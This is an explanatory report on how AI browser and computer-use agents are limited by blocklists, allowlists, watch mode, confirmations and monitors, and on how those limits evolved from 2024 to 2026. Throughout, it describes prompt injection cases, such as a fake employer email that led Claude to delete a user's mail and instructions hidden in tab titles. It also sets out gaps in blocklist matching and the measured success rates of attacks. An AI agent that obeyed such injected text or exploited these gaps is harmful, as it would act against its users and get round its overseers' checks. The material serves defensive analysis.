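# Site and task limits on AI agents that use browsers and computers

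## What the limits are and where they are enforced

A browsing agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites by reading pages, clicking and typing. A computer-use agent operates a whole desktop or browser through its screen, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI sells such agents as part of its chatbot ChatGPT, Anthropic as part of its chatbot Claude, and Google as part of the Chrome browser. All three companies limit what their agents do. Depending on the product, an agent may be blocked from certain sites, work on others only while the user watches or after the user agrees, decline some tasks, or leave some steps to the user.

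### How an agent pays a bill

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, takes a screenshot of a browser window and sends it to the model with the request. The model returns an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing an address. The scaffold performs the action and sends back a new screenshot. This loop repeats a few times each for the home page, the sign-in page, the list of bills and the payment form, until the model returns a message that the task is finished or a question for the user.

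Operator, the browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, worked from screenshots. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the model tended to misread random-looking strings such as Bitcoin wallet addresses, because it almost always read them from the screenshot instead of copying and pasting them. The reference number on a bill is a similar string. Later agents can also read pages as text. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists a text-based browser, a terminal and direct access to other services alongside the visual browser.

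Whatever form its input takes, the model only proposes actions, and other software carries them out on the website. A company that wants to prevent an action can therefore train the model not to propose it or write the software not to carry it out.

### Four kinds of limit

The company may have put the utility's payment site on a blocklist, a list of sites or categories of sites that the agent may not open. The scaffold then never loads the page, and the task ends. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, the 2025 announcement of a browser extension, lists financial services among the blocked categories. An allowlist instead lists the only sites the agent may open or act on.

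A sensitive-site list contains sites that the agent may use only with the user's permission or supervision. Operator's watch mode paused the agent on sites such as email services when the user stopped watching. ChatGPT's current cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, asks by default before it opens a new site, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

A limit can also apply to a task on any site. For example, the model may decline if the user asks it to pay a bill by bank transfer. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists banking transactions and decisions on job applications as examples of tasks the company trained the model to decline. These refusals are learned behavior that product code does not enforce.

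Confirmations and takeovers allow the task but pause it at one step. In a takeover, the user performs that step. Operator, for example, handed the browser to the user for passwords and card details. In a confirmation, the agent fills in the payment form but asks for approval before pressing the final button. Google's auto browse feature for Chrome uses both. Tabriz reports in *The new era of browsing* that testers had it check whether their bills were paid, but that for a purchase it asks the user to confirm or to complete the task.

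Site lists are crude because they work by address. Reading an electricity bill and changing the account's bank details happen on the same site, so a blocklist that stops one also stops the other. Refusals and confirmations can treat the two differently, but only if something, usually a model, identifies which one the agent is doing.

Website operators also block agents. OpenAI warns that a site may reject its cloud browser even though the same page works in the user's own browser. An agent that fails for this reason has not hit a limit set by its developer.

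### Who might cause the harm

OpenAI gave its reasons for Operator's safeguards by asking which party could be "misaligned": the user, the model or the website.

The user may ask for something harmful. In OpenAI's example, a user asked Operator to order 50 grams of MDP2P, a regulated chemical, to a home address, and Operator declined. A user who asks an agent to pay an electricity bill might be paying from somebody else's account.

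The model may make mistakes even when the user's request is innocent. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected uses, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. A 5% rate of such errors would be high for an agent that pays bills, but the figure is rough. With only 100 prompts, it is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, and OpenAI chose the prompts before the model had any public users.

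Because of these errors, OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse it. The agent may buy shoes after a confirmation, since a wrong pair is an annoyance. The company judged stock trading too risky and ruled it out altogether.

Finally, a website may contain a prompt injection, which is text placed in a page or message that tries to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. This can work because the model receives the attacker's text in the same input as the pages it needs for its task, and has to distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude was processing a user's inbox that contained an email posing as a message from the user's employer. The email asked for deletions in the name of "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary, and Claude deleted the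 user's emails. On the utility's site, the equivalent would be a planted notice with new bank details for payments. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* currently states that instructions from a website cannot authorize ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions. Applying this rule still requires a model to recognize that a given sentence came from the website and not from the user.

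Which limit helps depends on which of these parties is at fault. A confirmation protects well against the model's mistakes, because an honest user will usually object to a wrong recipient. Neither confirmations nor watch mode protects against a dishonest user, because the person approving or watching the action is the one who wanted the harm. Both help somewhat against a hostile website. OpenAI describes them as "speed bumps" for attackers, which seems about right, because the attacker must also fool the user or hope for a careless click.

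### Training, product code and monitoring

The model has a fuller view of the task than any other place where a limit can be enforced. It receives the user's words, the earlier conversation and the content of the pages, so a trained refusal can stop the purchase of a controlled chemical in a shop that no blocklist names. But refusal is not guaranteed, and no company reports refusals that work every time on every test. The model also has to judge what to do while reading the attacker's text. When OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios, the model was susceptible in 62% without any mitigation, in 47% with only added written instructions, and in 23% in its final form. OpenAI had built the set from attacks that had worked on older versions, so the 23% does not estimate the danger in ordinary browsing, and after a manual review the company considered only one remaining case truly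 concerning. The 47% result matters because companies also put limits into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product sends to the model ahead of the user's request, and these limits likewise depend on the model following them.

Product code works with much less information. A typical check uses the address of the page, the type of action and perhaps whether the user's tab is still active. It applies the same rule every time, and no text on a web page can change what a blocklist blocks. Some restrictions on ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, appear to be limits of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not download files, install extensions or reach other apps on the computer. Code can also keep information away from the model. When the cloud browser reaches a supported sign-in page, the user types the password into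 a separate form that sends it directly to the remote browser, and the model never receives it. But a simple check of this kind cannot interpret what an action means, so it treats a click on "Pay" the same way whether the money goes to the utility or to a fraudster.

In monitoring, other models, and sometimes people, check what the agent is doing. Operator had a second model that inspected the screen and paused the task when it detected a possible prompt injection. It caught 76 of 77 attempts collected from red-teaming sessions, in which testers play the attacker, and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. OpenAI says that after discoveries in one such session, it raised the monitor's recall (here, the share of attacks caught) from 79% to 99% in one day. This quick improvement is a good argument for monitoring, since a company can update a monitor without retraining the agent. But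 the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks in its test set until they were found by testers, who report their findings, as real attackers do not.

Monitoring across sessions is slower. OpenAI's automated and human reviewers can identify a pattern of abuse across many small tasks and revoke a user's access, but the payment may have gone through by then. This monitoring is also incomplete. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* says the product took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. The logs available to business customers for their own oversight contained the conversation but not the agent's individual actions.

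Anthropic's measurements from August 2026 give some idea of how much protection the layers provide together. @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* (2026) reports that the company now trains Claude on a library of known attacks, scans incoming page content with detectors it calls probes, and uses a classifier to compare each proposed action with the user's original request before the action runs. A red team wrote attacks for 129 scenarios, and Anthropic ran each scenario ten times per configuration. Without the probes and the classifier, the attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the newer Claude Opus 5. Adding only the probes lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 to just 16.7%. With both checks in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and the highest success rate that @IT gives for the newest models was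 0.3%.

So most of the improvement came from the newer model, and the outside checks stopped the remaining attacks. However, the red team had developed its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 with the classifier switched on would presumably succeed some of the time.

It's often hard to tell from outside whether a limit is trained into the model or enforced by the product's code. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "is designed to request confirmation" before consequential actions, which could describe either. The difference matters to developers who use a model through an API, because they supply their own scaffold and don't get the limits in the product's code.

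### The products from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has changed its agent most often. Operator first ran on a model built on GPT-4o, then moved to a version of o3, a reasoning model, in May 2025. OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT agent that July. OpenAI now marks ChatGPT agent's launch post as outdated, and its help page directs users to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work on July 9, 2026. Atlas stopped working on August 9, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*.

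| Released | Product | What the agent operates | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | A computer, through its screen | Claude for Chrome added a browser interface in August 2025 |
| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | A remote browser | Moved to an o3-based model in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Operator, o3 version | A remote browser | Became part of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 |
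| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | A virtual computer with browsers and a terminal | ChatGPT Work succeeded it |
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome, also Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | The user's Chrome browser | General release in August 2026; on sale |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | Atlas itself, a separate browser | Closed in August 2026 in favour of the ChatGPT desktop app and Chrome extension |
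| 2026 | Chrome auto browse (Google) | The user's Chrome browser | On sale in the United States and India |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | A cloud browser, a built-in browser, desktop apps or the user's Chrome | On sale |

Anthropic and Google have mostly made their existing tools available to more people. Claude's Chrome extension began with 1,000 subscribers and reached general release on all paid plans on August 26, 2026, although Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos* (2026) found that Anthropic's help centre still labelled it a beta the next day. The extension's side panel now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Batista's *Claude agora navega pela web de 2 jeitos* (2026) reports that Cowork now also has its own browser. Google brought Chrome's auto browse feature to Android phones in the United States in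 August and to India in October. In December it extended the feature to subscribers on its cheaper AI Plus plan in both countries, according to McNeal's *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (2026).

The name ChatGPT Work covers several scaffolds. The cloud browser keeps its own cookies and sign-ins on a remote machine. Until August 2026 it could not sign in to websites, so it could not reach even an electricity bill. Notebookcheck noted that OpenAI's documentation had ruled out such sign-ins shortly before the change. The Chrome extension acts in the user's regular browser, including on sites where the user is already signed in. In Chrome, ordinary Chat can only read tabs, while Work can act on them (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). Users manage site permissions for the cloud browser, the built-in browser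 and Chrome in separate settings (OpenAI, *Using your computer and browser* and the cloud browser's help page), so a rule that OpenAI documents for one may not apply to the others.

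## Blocked sites and approved sites

A company that limits its agent by website has to choose which sites to list, and its software has to recognize those sites by their addresses. The choice of sites for Claude's browser extension changed considerably between 2025 and 2026. Any list of addresses has weaknesses as a way to recognize sites.

### How a site check works

Suppose a user asks an agent for the balance of an account at Northbank, an invented bank, and the model proposes to open northbank.example/accounts. Before loading anything, the scaffold extracts the host name, northbank.example, which identifies the website. It typically ignores the rest of the address, which identifies a page on that site. The scaffold then checks whether the host name is on a list, or looks up the site's category, and uses the result to allow or block the page.

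*Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)*, by the developer sshh12 (2026), uses the source code of Claude's extension to describe how it checks sites. The extension sends the domain to a server at Anthropic, which returns a category. Depending on the category, the extension opens the site normally, replaces the page with a block notice, or asks the user for permission every time without offering to remember the answer. A separate category marks sites that the user's employer has blocked. The extension reuses each result for five minutes and then checks with the server again. Anthropic can therefore change a site's category for users within minutes, without releasing a new version of the extension.

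Clicking a link or following an automatic redirect can take the browser to a new site, so checking only the addresses that the model proposes isn't enough. The extension has a separate permission for moving from one domain to another. Before it clicks, types or drags, it also checks that the tab is still on the domain for which the model planned the action. Otherwise, the tab could switch to another site after the first check and just before the click.

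If the user denies permission, the model receives an error instead of a result, and can report this or try another route. Users can find it hard to tell why an attempt failed. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* gives three reasons why Claude may be unable to open a site: the user has not granted permission, the site is in a blocked category, or the user's employer has restricted it. A fourth possible reason is that the site itself, such as a bank's, turns agents away. Browserbase, which supplies remote browsers to developers, shows a more specific notice saying that the session can only open domains on its allowlist but is still active, so the agent can continue on any permitted site.

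### Sites that a list misses

Northbank may sign its customers in at login.northbank.example, a subdomain of its main site. If the blocklist contains only northbank.example and the software requires an exact match, it won't block the sign-in page. The software can instead block northbank.example and every host name that ends in .northbank.example. Without the dot before "northbank", it would also block mynorthbank.example, a separate domain that could belong to anyone. Neither method blocks a credit card site that the bank runs under a different domain name.

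OpenAI leaves part of this problem to its business customers. According to its *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, a site rule applies to an origin (a protocol, host and port), so an administrator has to enter a pattern to cover several hosts. Someone who blocks a bank by copying its home page address may therefore leave a separate sign-in host open.

An unlisted bank is harder to catch. Suppose Millbrook Credit Union, also invented, opened its website last month and is not yet on any list. No form of matching will help, because nothing in the host name shows that the site handles money. The lookup presumably returns the unrestricted category, so the agent opens the site as it would a recipe site. A person or a classifier would have had to inspect the site beforehand to catch it. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that the company has probably not captured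 every site in its blocked categories and asks users to report omissions.

The effect of such an omission depends on the other settings. In the version that sshh12 examined in March 2026, the extension by default asked the user before each action on a new domain, so a Millbrook customer would still have been asked. The side panel now defaults to "Automatically approve", a mode in which an automated check screens each action and interrupts the user only when it finds a risk. A user who relies on this default is less likely to notice that the agent has reached an unlisted bank. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also describes a "Skip all approvals" mode, in which Claude acts without pausing and without an automated check.

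Blocking a bank's site also does little to protect banking information the user keeps elsewhere. Anthropic's example of a prompt injection is a to-do list or email containing invisible instructions for Claude to retrieve the user's bank statements and share them in a document. If the statements are attachments in the user's email, Claude can follow those instructions without opening any bank's website.

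### How Claude's blocklist changed

When Anthropic launched the extension in August 2025, it blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content. The help pages soon described the financial category in more detail. A copy posted by thedavidyoungblood, *Getting Started with Claude in Chrome*, lists financial services and banking sites, investment and trading platforms, and cryptocurrency exchanges, along with adult sites and known sources of pirated content.

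Anthropic's current safety page is much more permissive about financial sites. According to a copy from 21 November 2026, Anthropic still blocks sites with adult or pirated content, but Claude asks for permission before it opens financial sites.

Anthropic does not appear to have announced the change, so its date has to be inferred from copies of pages. The help pages that thedavidyoungblood posted mention the release of 18 December 2025 and were copied by 7 February 2026. By July, the personal blog Travis Media's *Claude for Chrome* (2026) reported that users had to grant access to financial sites explicitly. The change therefore came between 18 December 2025 and July 2026, probably after early February. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) had no entry about financial sites in a copy of 5 March 2026. This is weak evidence for a later date, because release notes would not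 necessarily record a change made on Anthropic's server. The code that sshh12 read that month already had a category that makes the extension ask every time, so Anthropic may only have needed to move the banks into it.

Anthropic's own pages were then inconsistent. Copies of the troubleshooting page from 2 September and 2 November 2026 still listed financial services, banking, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories blocked by default. The wording exactly matches the older help pages, although Anthropic had since updated other parts of the troubleshooting page, so the most likely explanation is that nobody corrected the sentence. A customer whose bank fails to load would naturally consult this page and conclude that Claude never opens banking sites.

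The relaxation did not extend to transactions. The older help pages allowed Claude to make a purchase or a financial transaction if the user approved it, but by August 2026 the permissions guide listed both among the actions that Claude may not take at all. So Claude could open a bank's website with permission and read a balance, but not make a transfer. Anthropic also still strongly advises users against managing financial accounts with the extension.

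The company describes its blocked sites as "sensitive, high-risk" but doesn't explain each category, and the reasons probably differ. A bank is risky mainly because a mistake there is expensive, and this risk falls as the agent becomes more reliable. Adult sites, piracy sites and the sites tied to illicit activity that OpenAI has blocked for its agents are objectionable or dangerous in themselves, and a better model doesn't change that. If these are the reasons, one would expect finance to open first.

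### Sites that a list blocks by mistake

A category can also include sites that few people would consider dangerous. Sebastian Sosa, a developer who published a version of the extension without the list, unofficially put the number of blocked domains at 58, according to AI Productivity's *Open-Source Clone of Claude's Browser Extension Removes All Domain Blocks* and Product Hunt's *Open Claude in Chrome*. They include Bloomberg, Tinder and Reddit as well as banks. The categories that Anthropic publicly names do not include news, dating or discussion forums. Perhaps a classifier filed Bloomberg under finance because it reports on markets, and Reddit under adult content because some of its forums contain it. A complete list of only 58 domains would also omit nearly all of the world's banks.

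Overblocking makes harmless tasks fail, such as summarizing market news or looking up a bank's opening hours. The safety page includes a request for users to report sites missing from the blocked categories, but no similar request for sites included by mistake. A company that collects only reports of missing sites will tend to make its blocklist longer.

Overblocking can also weaken the limit, since it gives harmless users a reason to look for software without one. The advertised attraction of Sosa's version was that it had no blocklist. Asking for permission on financial sites removes some of this incentive, but it relies on the user's judgment, which the old rule did not.

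### Whether the list stopped attacks

Anthropic's launch tests do not show how much the blocklist contributed to safety, because the company reported only the combined effect of its new safeguards. These included revised system prompts and the blocked categories, and Anthropic had begun to test classifiers that look for suspicious instructions. The company ran 123 test cases, covering 29 attack scenarios, in a mode where Claude worked without asking for most approvals. The prompt injections succeeded in 23.6% of cases before Anthropic added the safeguards and in 11.2% afterwards.

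The 23.6% baseline is slightly unclear. Anthropic's text describes it as the rate without safety mitigations, but the chart's caption describes the same condition as the browser product with only previous mitigations. In a smaller test of four attack types specific to browsers, such as instructions hidden in a tab's title or in form fields that people can't see, the new safeguards reduced the rate from 35.7% to zero. Blocking bank sites is unlikely to explain that result, since these attacks depend on how Claude reads a page and not on which site it visits.

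A later test, which Anthropic ran in November 2025, allows a rough upper bound. An automated attacker tried and combined many techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic compared each model on its own, with the launch safeguards, and with an improved set of safeguards.

| Model | Attack success, model only | With launch safeguards | With improved safeguards |
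|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Together, the launch safeguards lowered the rate by between 0.4 and 3.1 percentage points. If the blocklist was active during the test, it contributed at most that much. The rate fell much more with the improved safeguards, but financial sites were blocked both before and after the change. Anthropic attributed its progress to training, better classifiers and human testers, and did not mention the blocklist.

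The list may still have been useful, because a success rate counts every successful attack equally, whether the attacker deletes a newsletter or empties a bank account. A blocklist mostly affects the more serious outcomes. An attacker who has taken control of the agent still can't use it on a bank's site if that site is blocked. To measure this effect, Anthropic would have to report what the successful attacks achieved with and without the list.

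Travis Media describes two security flaws that show why this protection matters. The first, ShadowPrompt, let any website send instructions to the extension as if the user had typed them. Researchers disclosed it in December 2025, and version 1.0.41 fixed it. In May 2026, Manifold Security reported the second flaw, which let a malicious extension in the same browser forge clicks and start Claude tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail. It was still unfixed in mid-July.

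Training against prompt injection gives limited help in such cases, because the false instruction reaches the model as a request from the user. A blocklist still works because it only needs to check the address. A permission request also offers some protection. Manifold's forged tasks still produced a confirmation screen if the user had kept approvals on, but the severity rating rose from high to critical if the user had let Claude act without asking. The move from blocking banks to asking about them could significantly weaken protection for those users.

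The attack success rates Anthropic reports are now much lower. Its help pages from the turn of the year gave a rate of about 1% for Opus 4.5, and its current safety page gives less than 0.08% in connection with Opus 4.8. Both figures come from internal tests that combine techniques known to be effective, so they are probably comparable, which would make the improvement more than tenfold. Neither is directly comparable with the 11.2% from the launch, which came from a different set of attacks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in that original evaluation succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the outside checks. The launch test is therefore now too easy to distinguish the newest models, although harder attacks still worked against Opus 5 when Anthropic removed those checks.

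Anthropic gives both the lower figures and the looser rule on finance on the same safety page but does not link them, although the order of events would fit a link. It did link a different decision to better resistance to attacks, writing in November 2025 that this improvement had informed its choice to offer the extension to all Max plan subscribers. Anthropic may have reasoned in the same way about banks, or it may have responded to customers who wanted help with their finances.

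### Approving sites instead of blocking them

An allowlist blocks every site that isn't on it, including obscure ones like Millbrook Credit Union, which the blocklist missed. But someone has to know in advance which sites a task requires. Paying an electricity bill may involve the utility's main site, a separate sign-in host and a payment company, and the agent will stop at whichever one is missing from the list. It's hardly possible to write the list beforehand when the task is to find the cheapest flight.

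Google's design for Chrome, called Agent Origin Sets, reduces this drawback by separating the sites an agent may only read from those on which it may also act. An agent paying an electricity bill could read a page that compares tariffs, but click and type only on the utility's site. If the comparison page contained a hidden instruction to enter the user's account number into a form on a third site, the agent might be misled by it but could not fill in the form, because that site is not one where it may act.

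The separation works less well when the attack and the damage occur on the same site. An agent that answers email needs to read and send messages, so the mail service has to be among the sites where it can act. An attacker can then send a message that tells the agent to forward other messages, which it can do without leaving the site. The protection also depends on how well Chrome chooses the sites for each task. If Chrome admits too many, the agent can act almost anywhere, and if it admits too few, ordinary tasks fail.

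Claude's extension can build a small allowlist for a single task. In the mode that Anthropic now calls "Manually approve", Claude writes a plan that names the websites it intends to use and describes its approach. After the user approves the plan, Claude may use only those sites and must ask before adding another. In the code that sshh12 examined, the plan lists domains and describes roughly three to seven intended actions, and the user's approval authorizes those domains in advance.

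Claude can write this plan before reading most of the pages that the task involves, so an attacker's page has less opportunity to add a site to the list. Some text from websites can still reach the model first, though. According to sshh12, the model receives the titles and addresses of the tabs in its current group along with the user's request, and Anthropic's own tests included attacks through tab titles. The user also has to check the plan carefully, because it is easy to approve a list of six domains without noticing that one imitates the name of the user's bank. The side panel now defaults to automatic approval, so users who want a plan of this kind have to choose it.

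Employers can maintain an allowlist more easily, because their staff use a fairly stable set of tools. Anthropic has let administrators set allowlists and blocklists since 18 December 2025. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* recommends that they start with a restrictive allowlist and extend it as they become familiar with the extension. Administrators can use a blocklist to block sites beyond the categories Anthropic already blocks. The same lists apply to the extension and to the browser built into Claude Cowork.

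These lists have become more important because Anthropic changed the default for its largest customers. In the help pages from the turn of the year, the extension was off for companies on the Enterprise plan until an administrator enabled it. By November 2026, it was on unless the company had already disabled it. For organizations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, the extension still stays off until an administrator enables it, and then blocks every site until the administrator allows specific ones or changes that default.

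Anthropic's lists restrict only Claude. If an employee types a blocked address into Cowork's built-in browser, the page loads with a banner about the organization's policy, and Claude's tools stop working on that page. If a list blocks a site unnecessarily, the employee can still do the task by hand.

OpenAI's business settings let an administrator create an allowlist by setting the default to Block and adding rules for approved sites. If two rules conflict, Block takes precedence, so a broad permission can't override a specific prohibition. Administrators can also control uploads and downloads separately from site access, so an agent might be able to read a supplier's order page but not upload a company file to it. This resembles Chrome's distinction between reading and acting, except that a person sets the rule in advance for every task.

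*Comet Policies and Controls*, by Morales, describes more than 500 policies that companies can apply to Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity that has a built-in agent. Most of these policies also exist in the software underlying Chrome. Some block or allow particular sites and address patterns. Because the policies apply to the browser, they presumably restrict the employee as well as the agent. A company that wants to keep only the agent out of its payroll system would need a narrower control.

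### Government sites

Anthropic treated government websites differently from banks from the beginning. Its October 2024 post on developing computer use described measures to steer Claude away from government websites, which is a weaker limit than blocking them.

Government sites are not named among the blocked categories that Anthropic has since published for its browser extension, whether in the launch announcement of August 2025, the help pages at the turn of the year, or the safety page of November 2026. The current page doesn't include them in its rule about asking for permission either. It mentions government only alongside banking and healthcare, in its advice to use a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts.

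Anthropic's usage rules for agents prohibit users from spamming government services, emergency systems and crisis helplines, but they don't restrict ordinary visits to these sites. No published site block would prevent Claude from filling in a form on a tax authority's website for a user, though an employer could add the site to its own blocklist.

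## Sites the agent may use only with supervision or permission

A company can also let its agent use a sensitive site only if the user watches, or agrees before the page opens. Three products that OpenAI released in 2025 required users to watch the agent on certain sites, a rule the company called watch mode. Google's Chrome instead asks the user to agree, as does Claude's extension now that Anthropic no longer blocks financial sites. OpenAI's newer products also ask for agreement.

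### How watch mode worked

Suppose a user asks Operator to find the latest electricity bill in a webmail account. Operator opens the mail site, the user signs in, and Operator recognizes the site as sensitive. While the user stays on the page, Operator continues its usual loop of screenshots and actions. If the user goes to another page or becomes inactive, Operator pauses the task and displays a warning. The user can resume the task later.

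Software can only infer whether a person is paying attention, using signs such as which tab is in front and, presumably, how recently the user moved the mouse or typed. Someone who leaves the mail page open and looks at a phone would count as present until the product classed them as inactive.

Watch mode also lets the agent act without waiting for the user's approval, which a confirmation would require. If the agent starts writing to the wrong person, the user would have to stop it before it reaches the send button. Watch mode is more useful for errors that trigger no confirmation, such as opening private messages unrelated to the bill. OpenAI gave email as its example because Operator might inadvertently share sensitive information there.

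The number of errors users caught this way is unknown. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%, but it attributed this mainly to confirmations and gave no separate figure for watch mode. In the prompt injection tests, watch mode covered the one remaining case that the company found truly concerning. The monitor had also caught that case, so the tests don't show that watch mode added any protection.

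### From Operator to Atlas

When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, it named email and financial services as sites that required close supervision. ChatGPT agent, released that July, had a stricter version of this requirement. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the supervision, called watch mode, came on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task.

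OpenAI didn't explain why supervision continued after the agent left the mail site. One good reason is that an agent that has read an inbox still has the messages in its context when it moves to another site, where a hostile page can try to extract them. OpenAI tested the model against such attacks without the product's other safeguards, using scenarios from red-teaming. The model resisted 78% of attempts to extract data already in the conversation, and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. The o3 version of Operator had resisted 80% and 75%.

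ChatGPT agent could also read Gmail through a connected app, without opening the mail site in its visual browser. As OpenAI worded the rule, this access did not turn on watch mode.

OpenAI described watch mode as a measure "at launch" and wrote that it might revisit the decision as it improved other safeguards and learned from deployment. Three months later, it included a version in the Atlas browser. According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), Atlas alerted the user to a sensitive site and paused the agent if the user moved away from its tab.

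| Product | Examples OpenAI gave | What paused the agent | When the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Email and financial services | The user left the page or became inactive | On the sensitive site |
| ChatGPT agent | Signed-in email and bank accounts | The user left the conversation or became inactive | From the sensitive context to the end of the task |
| Atlas | Financial institutions | The user left the tab | On the sensitive site |

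### Whether email is still covered

The example for Atlas comes from a June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. The page mentions "specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions", which leaves unclear whether email sites are included.

Watch mode in Atlas probably covered email at launch, but it's unclear whether it still did by 2026. At launch, OpenAI mostly referred readers to the ChatGPT agent system card for Atlas's defences against prompt injection, and that card names email as a site where watch mode applies. In February 2026, OpenAI made the Atlas agent more persistent at tedious work and gave the example of extracting action items from hundreds of emails, a task few people would want to watch. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes from October 2025 to March 2026 do not mention any change to watch mode.

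OpenAI has since closed both products, but it still had a description of watch mode on its ChatGPT agent help page in September 2026.

For the products that replaced them, OpenAI's help pages describe no watch mode and no special rule for email or banks. Like the cloud browser, the desktop app's built-in browser asks by default before it uses any new website, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The user therefore gets the same permission request for a webmail site as for a shop, and doesn't have to stay and watch afterwards.

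Requiring the user to stay present would defeat much of the purpose of the cloud browser. OpenAI advertises that a task can continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. Working without the user present carried less risk before the cloud browser could sign in to websites. Now that it can, the agent again has the kind of access that triggered watch mode in ChatGPT agent, but without the supervision. OpenAI's current examples include signing in to a utility account to compare plans and updating records in accounting software.

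OpenAI also added a separate model that checks sign-in requests and their destinations for signs of phishing before the user enters a password. This protects the password but doesn't limit what the agent does once it is signed in. After sign-in, the user has to rely on the agent's resistance to attacks and on confirmations before consequential actions.

Permission requests and watch mode also help with different problems. If a user asked for a recipe and the agent tries to open a bank's website, a permission request gives the user a good chance to notice that something has gone wrong. But if the user asked the agent to sort an inbox, they will expect a request to open the mail site. The agent may encounter a malicious email only after the user has agreed and perhaps closed the computer.

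### Chrome's list of sensitive sites

According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Chrome's agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens a smaller set of sensitive sites, such as those dealing with banking transactions or personal medical information. Chrome identifies these sites by checking the address against a fixed list, without using a model.

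Chrome treats sending a message as a sensitive action, for which the agent "will try to pause" and ask. Parker's wording is stronger for the site list, where the agent "will require" confirmation, but Parker's examples do not include email. Software can reliably check a site's address against a list, but a model may fail to recognize that a click will send a message.

Google's help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, uses more cautious language for both. A July 2026 copy says Gemini "aims to" ask before it accesses sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. Those words apply to a whole list of confirmations, some of which probably depend on a model, so they aren't good evidence that Google has loosened the site check.

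Chrome also uses models to check whether each new site the agent proposes is relevant to the task. If the user asked for a bank balance, the bank's site is relevant, but Chrome still asks the user because the bank is on the fixed list. The relevance check should reject a recipe site for this task, even though that site would not be on the list. Parker notes that the first version of this system was simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites where the agent may both read and act.

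### A fixed list or a model's judgment

A fixed list of sites is consistent and hard to manipulate, but it would omit the newly opened Millbrook Credit Union. It would also make the agent ask permission to visit a listed bank's site even if the user wanted only the opening hours.

A model could identify Millbrook as a financial institution from its name and treat the opening hours as harmless. But its answers may vary, and the information it needs for a good decision may come from the attacker. To address the second problem, Google's User Alignment Critic, a model that checks the agent's actions, receives only a description of the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. This prevents an attacker from addressing the critic directly through a page, but the critic also has less information about what the agent has found there.

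The cloud browser's "Auto approve" setting is a poor substitute for a list of sensitive sites. With this setting, ChatGPT reviews the address and asks the user only if the site seems unsafe. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes this as a check for relevance and risk. A well-known bank's legitimate website could easily pass such a check when the task involves banking. Chrome would ask the user about the same bank, because its list includes sites where a mistake would be serious, not only sites that look dangerous.

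OpenAI's default setting, "Always ask", avoids this problem but produces more requests. Comparing flights on ten unfamiliar sites could lead to ten requests, almost all of them harmless. Users may stop reading the requests or switch to Auto approve. Chrome's shorter list makes each request more informative if the list contains the right sites.

### Logged-out mode

Atlas users could also restrict the agent's access to their accounts by running it in logged-out mode. A website normally identifies a signed-in user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request. In logged-out mode, the agent did not use the browser's existing cookies and could not sign in to an account without the user's specific approval. It could still open Northbank's public pages and sign-in form, but it could not see the account balance unless the user approved signing in.

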